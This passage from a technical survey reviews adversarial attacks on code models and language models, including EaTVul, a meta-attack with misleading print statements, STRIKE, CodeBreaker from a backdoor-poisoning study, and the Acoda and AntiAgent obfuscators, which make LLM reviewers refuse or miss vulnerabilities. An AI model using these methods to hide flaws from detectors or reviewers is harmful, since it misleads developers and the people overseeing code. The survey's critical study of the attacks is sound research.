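2. A support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, picks out influential samples. These are the safe functions closest to the boundary with the vulnerable ones.
3. The attacker averages the attention weights over these functions to find influential features, meaning the tokens that seem to matter most to the surrogate. In one example they include `static`, `const` and `strstr`, a C function that searches text.
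4. ChatGPT writes snippets around these tokens, using some of the surrounding code as context. Its first attempts can run to more than 25 lines, so a second request asks for a shorter version with names that fit the program better. The limit is fewer than eight lines.
5. A program-analysis tool discards snippets that don't compile or that share data with the original program. The rest go into a pool.
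6. A fuzzy genetic algorithm chooses snippets from the pool and combines them.

The algorithm in the last stage gives each candidate s a score:

score(s) = ASR(D with s inserted) − λ × (number of lines in s)

Here D is a group of vulnerable programs, and λ controls the penalty for length. The algorithm sorts the candidates into clusters by score. "Fuzzy" means that a candidate can belong partly to several clusters, which gives weaker candidates some chance of surviving. The algorithm then joins snippets from the two best clusters to make new candidates. ALERT searches for new names separately for each program, while EaTVul looks for additions that work on many programs. (STRIKE, which puts the language model inside a search loop, also inserts dead code in blocks.)

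The main targets were three detectors: AST-EVD and Asteria, which use syntax trees, and LineVul, which is based on a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Liu and colleagues tested each one on five datasets. Two contain functions from Asterisk, a telephone system, and OpenSSL, an encryption library. Two others, CWE119 and CWE399, each cover one broad type of flaw, and the fifth, SARD, is a large collection of test programs. These are the average success rates over the five datasets:

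| Detector | 1 snippet | 2 snippets | 3 snippets | 4 snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-EVD | 50.8% | 73.0% | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| Asteria | 66.8% | 79.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| LineVul | 38.6% | 72.2% | 90.4% | 98.6% |

With four snippets, the attack had a 100% success rate in 12 of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of more than 83% for three or more snippets, but the full results include a rate of 78% for AST-EVD on CWE119.

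Some of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The Asterisk dataset has only 102 vulnerable functions, and 15% of the data went into the test set, so a 100% success rate on that test set covers about 15 functions. The genetic algorithm also keeps running until one of its candidates succeeds on every program in the group. Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether they report results for those same programs. If they do, the perfect scores partly reflect the stopping rule.

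The amount of added code may also explain some of the success. Four snippets of seven lines each would add 28 lines, about three times the length of `count_above`, and the experiments don't include meaningless padding of the same length. Some evidence suggests that the content matters too. ChatGPT's shortened snippets succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for its longer first versions. Choosing carefully from the pool also helped. Among the 20 functions ranked most vulnerable, the genetic algorithm succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for random choices from the same pool.

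EaTVul also did better than two automatic obfuscators, which are programs that disguise code. On three types of flaw in C and C++, it succeeded 84% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 52% to 66% for a gradient-based obfuscator and 20% to 44% for one called Milo. Its success rates against two Java detectors were 87% and 89%.

EaTVul is a black-box attack, but the attacker needs training data that overlaps with the target's. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because developers usually train detectors on public vulnerability records. In their discussion of limitations, they describe the requirement more strongly, as knowledge of the training data, and acknowledge that a real attacker may not have it. They don't report the number of queries, which could be large because scoring a single candidate means querying the target on every program in the group.

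Liu and colleagues describe the snippets as dead code, but their published example of a shortened snippet contains a loop that runs and prints its counter ten times, which changes the program's output. Checking for shared data wouldn't catch this, because the snippet doesn't use any of the original program's variables.

### The meta-attack: inventing an opposite summary

EaTVul needs a surrogate and a search to find useful words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed MHM, tried a much simpler method against code summarization in *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*. They hid the name of a Python function and asked general-purpose models to choose a name for it from a list of words. The correct answer was the original name.

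Their "meta-attack" asks a language model to invent a misleading answer and write messages to match it:

1. The model suggests an opposite for the correct name. For a function called `open`, it might suggest `close`.
2. The researchers temporarily give the function this false name and insert one or more print statements at random places, with the messages left blank.
3. The model fills in the blanks. Because it sees the false name, it may write messages about closing something.
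4. The researchers remove the false name and ask for a summary of the function, which now contains the misleading messages.

The attacker and the target appear to be the same model, since the paper describes the model as generating the attack by itself. The attack uses no search and doesn't use the target's answer to improve the messages.

For comparison, the researchers also ran a transfer attack, which creates adversarial rewrites for one model and then tries them on another. They took 1,000 functions that a small summarization model had named correctly and used its gradients to choose changes that would mislead it. These changes included renaming, dead code and print statements, in up to five places. The attack succeeded 44.76% of the time against the small model. The researchers then gave the same rewrites to larger models, counting only the functions that each model had originally named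 correctly:

| Target | Transfer attack | Meta-attack, 1 print | Meta-attack, 5 prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.49% | 40.69% | 50.91% |
| GPT-4 | 21.04% | 18.66% | 21.94% |

The meta-attack with five print statements did much better than the transfer attack against GPT-3.5. Against GPT-4, it was ahead by less than a percentage point, or about six of the 670 functions GPT-4 had named correctly. The transfer attack succeeded 22.99% of the time against Claude 2 and 25.11% against Claude Instant, but the researchers didn't try the meta-attack on those models.

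The experiment didn't include neutral messages, so it isn't clear how much the misleading ones contributed, even on GPT-3.5. An earlier version of the study, *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), had the models choose from 500 names, one correct and the rest random, because the full list of about 14,000 didn't fit in the prompt. If the meta-attack used the same kind of list, the invented opposite would usually have been missing from it. Any wrong name counted as a success, so the messages may have worked as much by confusing the model as by steering it toward the opposite meaning.

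Like the print statements that GPT-4o added to LeetCode solutions, these messages change the program's output, so the rewrites are only loosely equivalent to the originals. This could cause a failure if another program reads that output.

### Defending the models with prompts

Outside researchers couldn't retrain models such as GPT-4 on adversarial rewrites in the usual way, so Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt instead. In one defense, they added examples of altered functions with their correct names. In another, they told the model to remove print statements and branches with false conditions before choosing a name.

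They also had GPT-4 write the removal instructions. In one version, GPT-4 saw only pairs of original and altered functions. In the other, the researchers also gave it information about the kinds of changes the attacker could make. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with each defense:

| Defense | GPT-3.5, transfer | GPT-3.5, 5 prints | GPT-4, transfer | GPT-4, 5 prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
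| None | 29.49% | 50.91% | 21.04% | 21.94% |
| Examples of altered code | 30.15% | 43.33% | 14.63% | 8.81% |
| Handwritten instructions | 24.71% | 41.68% | 16.57% | 12.69% |
| GPT-4's instructions, from examples | 10.48% | 38.88% | 4.30% | 17.91% |
| GPT-4's instructions, knowing the changes | 6.07% | 40.69% | 3.86% | 22.24% |

GPT-4's instructions worked very well against the transfer attack. With the best of them, GPT-4 misnamed 3.86% of the altered functions and about 5% of the unaltered ones, so the attack no longer had a visible effect.

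The same instructions did not protect GPT-4 against the meta-attack with five print statements. Its error rate was 22.24%, slightly higher than with no defense. Showing it examples of altered code worked best against this attack, although that had been one of the weaker defenses against the transfer attack. On GPT-3.5, the meta-attack succeeded at least 38% of the time against every defense.

The wording of the instructions may be part of the reason. The handwritten version told the model to remove print statements, while GPT-4's most detailed version told it to remove *added* ones. Five messages that all fit the same false story may look like part of the original program rather than additions. The wording wouldn't explain everything, because with only one print statement the two versions did about equally well on GPT-4, at 11.79% and 12.99%.

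The defenses could also make models less accurate on unaltered code. On Claude 2, the handwritten instructions lowered the transfer attack's success rate only from 22.99% to 20.97%, and they made the model misname almost 18% of the unaltered functions it had previously named correctly. In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues also tried letting models answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5 gave that answer on 83% of the altered functions and 28% of the unaltered ones, while GPT-4 never gave it.

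### Familiar functions with small bugs

Inserted code can also mislead a model without any false messages. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) found that models often recognize a well-known piece of code but miss a small change that makes it work differently. Their familiar-pattern attack inserts a common function with a bug, then makes a branch depend on the function's result.

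One of their examples is a vowel check that leaves out a letter. Adapted to `count_above`, it might look like this:

```c
int is_vowel(char c)
{
    return strchr("aeio", c) != NULL;
}

int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    if (is_vowel('u'))
        limit = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] > limit)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
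}
```

The list of vowels has no "u", so `limit` never changes and the function returns the same number as before. A model that treats `is_vowel` as correct will predict that `limit` becomes zero. This addition meets the strict definition of equivalence, unlike an extra print statement.

In the automated version of the attack, GPT-4o first writes a function that implements a common algorithm and a call to it with fixed inputs. The generator runs the code and checks that GPT-4o can predict the result. GPT-4o then adds a small bug, and the generator runs the new version to confirm that the result is different. Finally, the generator inserts the altered function into a program and checks whether GPT-4o now predicts the wrong behavior.

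Most attempts failed when Bernstein and colleagues ran the generator in two settings, one imitating textbook algorithms and the other real-world code. With 1,000 attempts and one try at a bug in each, it found 81 working patterns in one setting and 88 in the other. Each attempt cost about one cent, and each working pattern cost a few cents.

They then inserted ten of the patterns into 50 Python functions, also written by language models, and asked three models to predict the output. This experiment included the control that is missing from the EaTVul and meta-attack experiments, since the researchers also inserted the same familiar functions without the bugs. The table shows how often the models were right:

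| Model | Original program | Correct function added | Buggy function added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |

Adding a correct function lowered average accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and adding the bug lowered it by another 70. The extra length and complexity therefore explain very little of the failure. The generator had selected the patterns because they fooled GPT-4o, which partly explains GPT-4o's very low score. The results for Claude and Gemini are better evidence of a general weakness, because neither model was used to choose the patterns.

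The models weren't relying mainly on names like `is_vowel`. When the researchers replaced the names in the inserted functions with random strings, the models' accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 18.9%. The attack also worked after the researchers translated the patterns by hand into C, Rust and Go, with average accuracy between 19% and 25%. A detailed warning about the attack, with an example, did not change the models' average accuracy on Python.

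The bugs also affected models rewriting code. Bernstein and colleagues asked the same three models to restyle the Python functions to look as if someone else had written them. With correct functions added, 84.3% of the rewrites still worked. With the buggy versions, 49.7% did, because the models often reproduced what the program appeared to do instead of what it did. An attacker model could make the same mistake when asked for an equivalent version of a program.

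OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, spotted most of the patterns that had fooled the other models. But one altered version of a standard algorithm for computing powers reduced their average accuracy from 100% to 13%. The researchers tested these models only informally, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the result doesn't show how often such patterns would work now. The attack assumes that the model only reads the program. A reviewing system that can run the code could check the value of `is_vowel('u')` directly.

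## Putting the language model inside a search loop

When a rewrite fails, AdvCodeGen tries another rule or prompt, but it doesn't use the failure to choose which one. A search loop uses the target model's output to choose what to try next. The attacker model proposes several rewrites, the target model scores them, and an ordinary algorithm keeps the best one and builds on it in the next round. ALERT already works this way, except that it takes its candidates from a list of names. EaTVul is an intermediate case, because its genetic algorithm searches a pool of snippets that ChatGPT wrote beforehand, and no new ones are generated during the search.

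### Language models as mutation operators

The search loop comes from genetic programming, which evolves programs by making random changes (mutations), testing the results and keeping the best. Random changes usually break code, so in *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) had a language model make the changes instead. They used a model trained on code edits from GitHub and the short messages programmers wrote to describe them. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model produced an edit that a person might have made.

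Researchers compared mutation by a language model with random mutation on a small function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing by two. They planted up to five bugs in the function, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, and counted how often a single mutation fixed all of them. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could fix all five in one step. General models that followed written instructions did even better, so the method didn't require training a special model.

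Being able to make several matching changes at once is also useful for adversarial rewrites. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop means moving the counter's starting value, its test and its update, and a program with only some of those changes may not compile or may never finish.

The full method combined the language model with an evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, that called it, and further trained the model on its own successes. Starting from one handwritten program, the method produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build simulated walking robots. MAP-Elites sorts solutions into a grid by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) still uses such a grid.

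*Language Model Crossover* (2023) extended the idea by giving a model several parent solutions as examples and having it continue the pattern, which combines features of the parents. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which pairs language models with an automatic evaluator to search for new mathematical constructions. In an adversarial attack, the target model takes the place of the evaluator, and a candidate scores well if the target performs badly on it.

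### How STRIKE works

STRIKE, introduced in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is a loop of this kind. It first uses a language model to change a program's structure, then renames identifiers without using a language model. The usual attacker model is OpenChat-3.5, an open model from 2023. The targets are versions of CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 fine-tuned for clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarization.

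The structural stage has four steps:

1. Tree-sitter divides the program into blocks. Some are simple statements, such as declarations, and others are control structures, such as loops and `if` statements. Where blocks are nested, STRIKE keeps only the innermost ones, so that changes don't overlap.
2. For each block, STRIKE sends the attacker model one request for ten rewritten versions.
3. STRIKE discards duplicates and versions that don't parse. It uses a pre-trained code model to compare the rest with the original block, and keeps the five most similar.
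4. It puts these versions back into the program and searches for the combination that does most damage to the target's answer.

STRIKE goes through these steps three times, with a different kind of change each time. It first asks the language model for one to four lines of dead code that look like a developer's temporary checks. The prompt forbids printing, calling other functions or changing existing variables, which rules out the altered output that the meta-attack's print statements caused. STRIKE then asks for equivalent forms of control structures, and finally for reorderings of statements that don't depend on each other. A filter rejects reorderings that lose a statement or appear to break a dependency between two of them.

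Each pass starts from the best program found so far, and the attack ends as soon as one version succeeds. STRIKE also runs validity checks before it counts a success. On `count_above`, the reordering pass would have no statements it could reorder, because `count` must be defined before the loop and the `return` must come after it.

### The score and one round of search

STRIKE tries to make a score A as low as possible. For a program x with correct label y or reference summary s:

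A(x) = M(x)[y] for classification

A(x) = BLEU-4(M(x), s) for summarization

For summarization, M(x) is the target's summary, and BLEU-4 is the version of BLEU that compares sequences of up to four words. Like Du and colleagues, STRIKE counts an attack as successful when the score is zero, but a correct summary can also score zero. For example, "Counts the array elements above a limit" shares no four-word sequence with "Return the number of values greater than limit".

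Suppose a vulnerability detector gives `count_above` a probability of 0.90 of being safe, which is the correct label. STRIKE tries three candidates at a time. In the dead-code pass, the first three might get these invented scores:

| Candidate | Added line | Position | Score | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `int last = n - 1;` | After `int count = 0;` | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| B | `int above = values[i] > limit;` | Before the `if` | 0.74 | 0.16 |
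| C | `int cap = limit;` | Before the `if` | 0.92 | −0.02 |

None of them brings the probability below 0.50, so the detector still gives the right answer. STRIKE keeps B, which lowered the score most:

```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int above = values[i] > limit;
        if (values[i] > limit)
            count++;
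    }
    return count;
}
```

Each of the next three candidates starts from this version and adds a change that STRIKE hasn't yet tried on it. If one scores below 0.74, it becomes the new starting point.

If none does, STRIKE tries another three. After two unsuccessful rounds in a row, it reduces the number of candidates per round to two. After two more, it reduces the number to one, and after another two it ends the pass. An improvement at any point resets the number to three. A pass that has stopped making progress therefore uses at most 12 more queries (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1).

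OpenChat-3.5 receives none of these scores. Each request contains only a standard instruction and a block of code. The scores affect which of its suggestions are kept and which version of the program it works on in the next pass, but not the instruction.

### Renaming after the structural changes

If the structural changes aren't enough, STRIKE moves on to changing names. It samples 256 programs from public data, picks the 32 least like the input, and collects all their identifiers. For each name in the input, it keeps the 30 collected names whose vectors are most similar to that name's vector. The aim is names that look reasonable individually but come from very different programs.

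The search then tries every candidate for every identifier and makes the single renaming that gives the lowest score. It repeats this for the remaining identifiers and stops after two renamings in a row that don't help. Like MHM, it accepts some bad moves, but it also keeps a copy of the best version so far.

This is thorough but takes many queries. `count_above` has six names, including its own, so choosing the first renaming takes up to 180 queries and working through all six takes up to 630. ALERT's greedy pass would need at most 163 queries for the function's five variables. STRIKE makes only about four to five requests to the attacker model per program, depending on the task.

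### Renaming still contributes most

Duan and colleagues removed parts of STRIKE to see how much each one contributed. These are the success rates averaged over the three tasks:

| Version | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRIKE | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| No dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
| No control-structure changes | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
| No reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
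| No structural changes at all | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
| No renaming | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

On average, renaming alone succeeded 55% of the time, the language model's structural changes alone 32%, and the two together 69%. The language-model part of STRIKE therefore added about 14 percentage points over renaming alone, which doesn't need a language model. Removing any one kind of structural change lowered the success rate by 4 to 10 points, so no single kind accounts for the gain.

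The results don't show whether those 14 points required a language model. Duan and colleagues removed the structural changes but didn't try replacing them with changes from an ordinary program, such as the stock rules in StyleTransfer. Some of the gain might come from changing the structure by any means, or from having more attempts.

The similarity filter may also limit what the language model can contribute. It keeps the five versions closest to the original according to a pre-trained code model, and the targets are pre-trained code models too, so the five versions that STRIKE discards could include the ones that would have confused a target most. However, requesting more than about ten candidates at a time did little to raise the success rate on clone detection with CodeBERT.

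### Trying a newer attacker model

Duan and colleagues also replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI. The results for two of the targets were:

| Target and task | Success, OpenChat-3.5 | Success, GPT-5-nano | Queries, OpenChat-3.5 | Queries, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 41.98% | 41.18% | 906 | 918 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 98.88% | 98.68% | 1,505 | 1,465 |
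| CodeBERT, summaries | 89.98% | 88.95% | 155 | 152 |
| CodeGPT, clones | 32.45% | 34.69% | 932 | 816 |
| CodeGPT, vulnerabilities | 98.82% | 91.54% | 1,409 | 332 |
| CodeGPT, summaries | 66.31% | 70.97% | 241 | 273 |

The newer model made almost no difference against CodeBERT and had mixed results against CodeGPT. One would expect this if most of the attack's success comes from renaming, since that stage is the same with either model. A comparison with renaming switched off would better show how the two attacker models differ. GPT-5-nano is also far from the strongest model available, so the test doesn't show what a model much better at programming could do.

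On the vulnerability task, STRIKE with GPT-5-nano used less than a quarter as many queries against CodeGPT but also succeeded less often. This is strange because failed attacks run to the end of the search and so normally use the most queries. Queries also fell by half for CodeT5 on the same task. GPT-5-nano's changes may have worked sooner when they did work, but the paper doesn't explain the drop in success.

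There is also some doubt about which vulnerability data the experiments used. Duan and colleagues name Juliet, a suite of C test programs, but their training, validation and test sets total 27,318 functions, exactly the size of the FFmpeg and QEMU dataset. CodeBERT's accuracy before the attack, 63.76%, is also the same figure Yang and colleagues reported for that dataset in 2022.

### Does training on STRIKE's rewrites protect against other attacks?

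To test this, Duan and colleagues split each test set in half. They ran an attack on one half, added the resulting rewrites to the original training data and fine-tuned the target again. Where the attack had failed, they used the rewrite that had lowered the score most. They then tested the new model on successful rewrites from the other half, including rewrites from attacks it hadn't been trained on.

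On vulnerability detection, these were the average accuracies on STRIKE's rewrites:

| Source of the added training data | Accuracy on STRIKE's rewrites |
|---|---|
| STRIKE | 68.62% |
| CODA | 55.36% |
| ALERT | 50.84% |

STRIKE has an advantage here because its detectors were trained on similar rewrites. But its training data also gave the best results against CODA's and ALERT's rewrites. On clone detection, it worked well against every attack, although data from some of the other attacks gave better protection against their own rewrites. On summarization, the differences were small. For ALERT's rewrites, the average BLEU-4 score was 13.64 after training on STRIKE's data, 13.56 after training on BeamAttack's and 12.93 after training on ALERT's own. Accuracy on unaltered code stayed about the same.

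The vulnerability figures need to be compared with those for a detector retrained without any rewrites. The detectors were right only about 64% of the time on ordinary functions, so their answers on many functions could easily change from one training run to the next. Since the test set consisted of rewrites that had fooled the earlier detector, a detector retrained without rewrites might have classified many of them correctly by chance. The researchers also tested the retrained models on a fixed set of rewrites, as with AdvCodeGen, and didn't run a new attack against them.

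### GPT-4 as the code transformer in CodeBreaker

CodeBreaker uses a simpler loop than STRIKE's. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built it as part of a study of poisoned training data, *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. The loop targets static analysis tools, which look for known patterns in code without running it, rather than a neural code model. Yan, Wang and colleagues also replaced the language model with older transformation rules while keeping the rest of the loop, a comparison that is missing for STRIKE.

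The loop keeps a pool of programs. In each round, GPT-4 writes a new version of every program in the pool, and ordinary code does all the scoring and selection. Each version gets a fitness score that combines how close its syntax tree is to the original's with how many of three analysis tools it passes. Versions that pass all three leave the loop as finished results. The others join the pool, which the code sorts by fitness and cuts to a fixed size.

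The original program enters the pool with a fitness of 3, while no unfinished version can score above 2. It therefore stays at the top, and GPT-4 tries to rewrite it again in every round. Some of the loop's success may come from these repeated attempts rather than from improving earlier versions.

For the comparison, Yan and colleagues took 20 of the 36 transformations that Quiring and colleagues had used against authorship attribution, adapting some from C and C++ to Python. The loop picked from these at random instead of calling GPT-4. They tested both versions of the loop on three cases and checked the results with two more analysis tools. The older transformations produced no programs that passed all five tools in two of the cases, and 2 out of 102 in the third. GPT-4's rewrites passed each tool between 62% and 100% of the time.

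Yan and colleagues also considered two existing obfuscation programs but found them too crude for the loop. One scrambled whole sections of code, and the other could only rename identifiers and add junk code.

With the same search loop, using GPT-4 instead of the 20 older transformations made a very large difference, partly because GPT-4 could make kinds of changes that weren't among the 20. But GPT-4's prompt also described what the tool was looking for and included an example, while the older transformations were chosen at random and applied anywhere they fitted. The comparison therefore doesn't separate GPT-4's skill at writing code from the help in its prompt.

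### Acoda: protecting code from analysis

*Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic search for defense. It is meant to let developers alter their programs so that a language model refuses to analyze them or misunderstands them. It has eight kinds of change, including alarming comments, suggestive names and code that never runs. Seven are ordinary rules. For the other, a language model works out what the program does and writes a false description of it, which Acoda adds as a comment.

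Language models do have other jobs in the loop. Three models of about seven billion parameters each, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, serve as targets and try to recover the original program. When a target replies in prose, GPT-3.5 decides whether the reply amounts to a refusal. A refusal scores 1 and an explanation scores 0. If the target returns code, Acoda calculates

score = [0.7 × (syntax errors + failed tests) + 0.3 × (complexity + similarity)] / 2

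where each measure runs from 0 to 1. It then averages the scores from the three targets. (As defined in the paper, the similarity term rises when the target's answer is closer to the original program. That looks like a mistake, because a close match means that the target understood the code.)

The search starts with eight versions of a program, each with one kind of change. The best 15% become parents, and each child is a copy of one parent plus one change taken from another parent. Two rounds produce programs with three changes. The stated settings can't be quite right, since 15% of eight is 1.2, which rounds down to one under the paper's rule and leaves no second parent to take a change from.

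Rao and colleagues compared the search with a random choice of changes on 100 Python programs. They counted both refusals and failed tests as successes:

| Target | Random choice: refusals | Random choice: total success | Genetic search: refusals | Genetic search: total success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 26% | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| CodeLlama | 21% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| CodeGemma | 0% | 62% | 0% | 50% |

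The search did better against two of the targets but worse against CodeGemma, which never refused. Refusals get the highest possible score, so the search favored changes that made the other two models refuse, even though those changes did less to confuse CodeGemma. Averaging over several targets can hide a loss like this against one of them.

These results also come from the same three models that guided the search. On seven other models, the highest success rate was about 70%, and larger models were generally harder to fool.

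The false descriptions were the only change that needed a language model, and they appeared least often in the final programs. Every final program contained warning comments, which ordinary rules can add. Acoda is therefore weak evidence for using a language model to write changes, even though language models do much of its scoring.

### Who writes and who chooses

*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AntiAgent, a system that developers can apply to a program before releasing it. During AntiAgent's search, a language model changes programs with known vulnerabilities, using a record of how a detection agent analyzed each earlier version. The search favors changes that make the detection agent worse at finding vulnerabilities and that differ from changes already found. AntiAgent then turns the successful changes into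 fixed rules.

When a developer protects a new program, the language model can only choose a rule and fill in its details, which is less likely to break the program than writing code freely. The search also has to be done in advance, because measuring whether the agent has missed something requires a known vulnerability, and a developer doesn't have one for a new program. On 40 JavaScript applications, four detection agents found 52% to 61% fewer vulnerabilities after AntiAgent's changes. The vulnerabilities remain in the code, so the changes could equally hinder an honest reviewer who has only the released version.

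The division of labor in the four systems is as follows:

| System | Language model's work | Work done by ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | Writes structural changes | Filters and combines changes; chooses new names |
| CodeBreaker | Writes every new version | Scores versions and manages the pool |
| Acoda | Writes false descriptions; acts as target; classifies replies | Makes the other seven kinds of change; selects parents |
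| AntiAgent | Writes changes during the search; later selects fixed rules | Scores changes; applies the rules |

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoTDeceptor*, have also reported a loop in which several language-model agents work together against models that review code.

### How much the feedback adds

A loop makes many attempts, so it will usually beat a single prompt even if its feedback is useless. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of attempts and have one of them ignore the scores until the end. Neither STRIKE's ablations nor Acoda's comparison includes this test.

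Outside adversarial attacks, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Generating programs in batches, with a random selection of earlier working programs in the prompt, matched or beat it on six. Neither simple method used scores to choose which programs to build on.

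Changing the range of possible solutions mattered more. When the researchers restated one problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods found a much better answer than any had before. MHM's success also depended heavily on which names it could use.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that hints in the prompt could make a search look better than it was. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert advice in its prompt, but in only one of three without it. The same problem affects CodeBreaker's comparison, where only GPT-4 received hints.

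Adversarial attacks differ from these mathematical problems in that a target model's confidence can fall gradually over several changes, as in the `count_above` example, so feedback may be more useful in attacks. In the renaming comparison by Dipongkor and colleagues, ALERT, which used the target's scores, did much better than GPT-4o, which did not have them, although ALERT had other advantages too.

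Loops can also waste attempts by repeating earlier changes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines added during evolutionary searches were identical to lines the same search had deleted earlier, and that this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. STRIKE avoids some of this waste by tracking which changes it has already tried on the current version of a program.

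## Whether the rewritten program still does the same thing

A search loop keeps the rewrite that most degrades the target model's answer, and a rewrite can change that answer by changing what the program does. If a rewrite removes the flaw from a vulnerable function, a detector that now labels the function safe is right. Similarly, if a rewrite makes two clones behave differently, a clone detector is right to stop labeling them as clones. Counting these cases as successful attacks makes the target model look more fragile than it is.

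An accidental repair can be very small. Suppose a faulty version of `count_above` has this loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
```

The `<=` makes the loop read one number past the end of the array. An attacker model that restyles the function may write the more common `i < n`, which fixes the flaw. Ordinary tests could easily miss this fix, because both versions return the same count unless the extra number is above the limit. For vulnerability detection, a rewrite must therefore keep the flaw as well as behave the same in normal use.

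### What each check can miss

Researchers can check a rewrite in five main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it shows | A mistake in `count_above` that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The code follows the grammar of the language | Renaming `limit` in the first line but not in the loop |
| Compiling | Names and types are consistent | Writing `>=` instead of `>` |
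| Unit tests | Results are right on a few chosen inputs | The same `>=`, if no test has a value equal to the limit |
| Differential fuzzing | Both versions agree on thousands of generated inputs | The same `>=`, if the generator never produces an equal value |
| Formal proof | Both versions agree on every input that the proof's assumptions allow | A difference outside those assumptions, such as a wrong value of `n` |

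Parsing needs only the function itself, so it is easy to use during a search. Compiling also needs the type definitions from the surrounding project, and tests need a program that can run. The usual vulnerability datasets contain isolated functions, so most attacks on detectors can check only that the rewritten function parses.

Differential fuzzing runs the original and the rewrite on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. It doesn't require correct answers worked out in advance, but it depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If a generator drew 32-bit numbers uniformly at random, 2,000 arrays of ten numbers would have about a 1-in-200,000 chance of containing a value equal to the limit, so the test would almost certainly miss the `>=` mistake.

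A formal proof avoids this problem, but no method can prove or disprove equivalence for every pair of programs. Jung and colleagues mention formal verification as a possible future addition to AdvCodeGen, along with symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths using symbols in place of particular values. Duan and colleagues say they don't claim formal equivalence for STRIKE's rewrites.

"Semantics-preserving" can therefore refer to different standards. The 2020 definition by Zhang and colleagues requires the same output on every legal input. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) uses the phrase for a rewrite that gives the expected output on a particular set of tests.

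### How often language models change a program's behavior

The best direct measurement comes from ordinary refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to make each of 364 Python programs faster and, separately, simpler. The programs came from three collections of programming problems. The prompts told the models to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

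This produced 4,368 rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer removed those that timed out or failed to compile, then ran the remaining 3,538 and the originals on 2,000 generated inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program. They used GPT-4 to identify which inputs each program could accept, and people checked its answers. They counted a rewrite as not equivalent if even one output differed from the original's.

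| Model | Rewrites not equivalent |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.58% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.73% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.01% |
| CodeLlama | 26.23% |
| StarChat2 | 34.24% |
| Codestral | 35.14% |

Overall, about 26% of the rewrites (933 of 3,538) changed the program's behavior. The true share may be higher, since this excludes 830 discarded rewrites. Counting all of those as failures would raise the figure to 40%, although some that timed out may have been correct but slow. Simplifying a program changed its behavior at least as often as speeding it up did.

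The tests that came with the problems missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or 21.65%. Having more tests didn't help much, since the APPS collection has about 21 per problem and MBPP has three, but both missed about 22%. If all the equivalent rewrites passed their tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were not equivalent. Testing is much better than no check, but any success rate that relies on tests alone may be inaccurate.

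Newer models may make fewer mistakes. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 make Java code more readable over five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. They ran 59,489 unit tests on the originals and rewrites, and 98.2% passed. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. Most of the genuine failures affected unusual cases such as empty input, while the rest of the program still worked.

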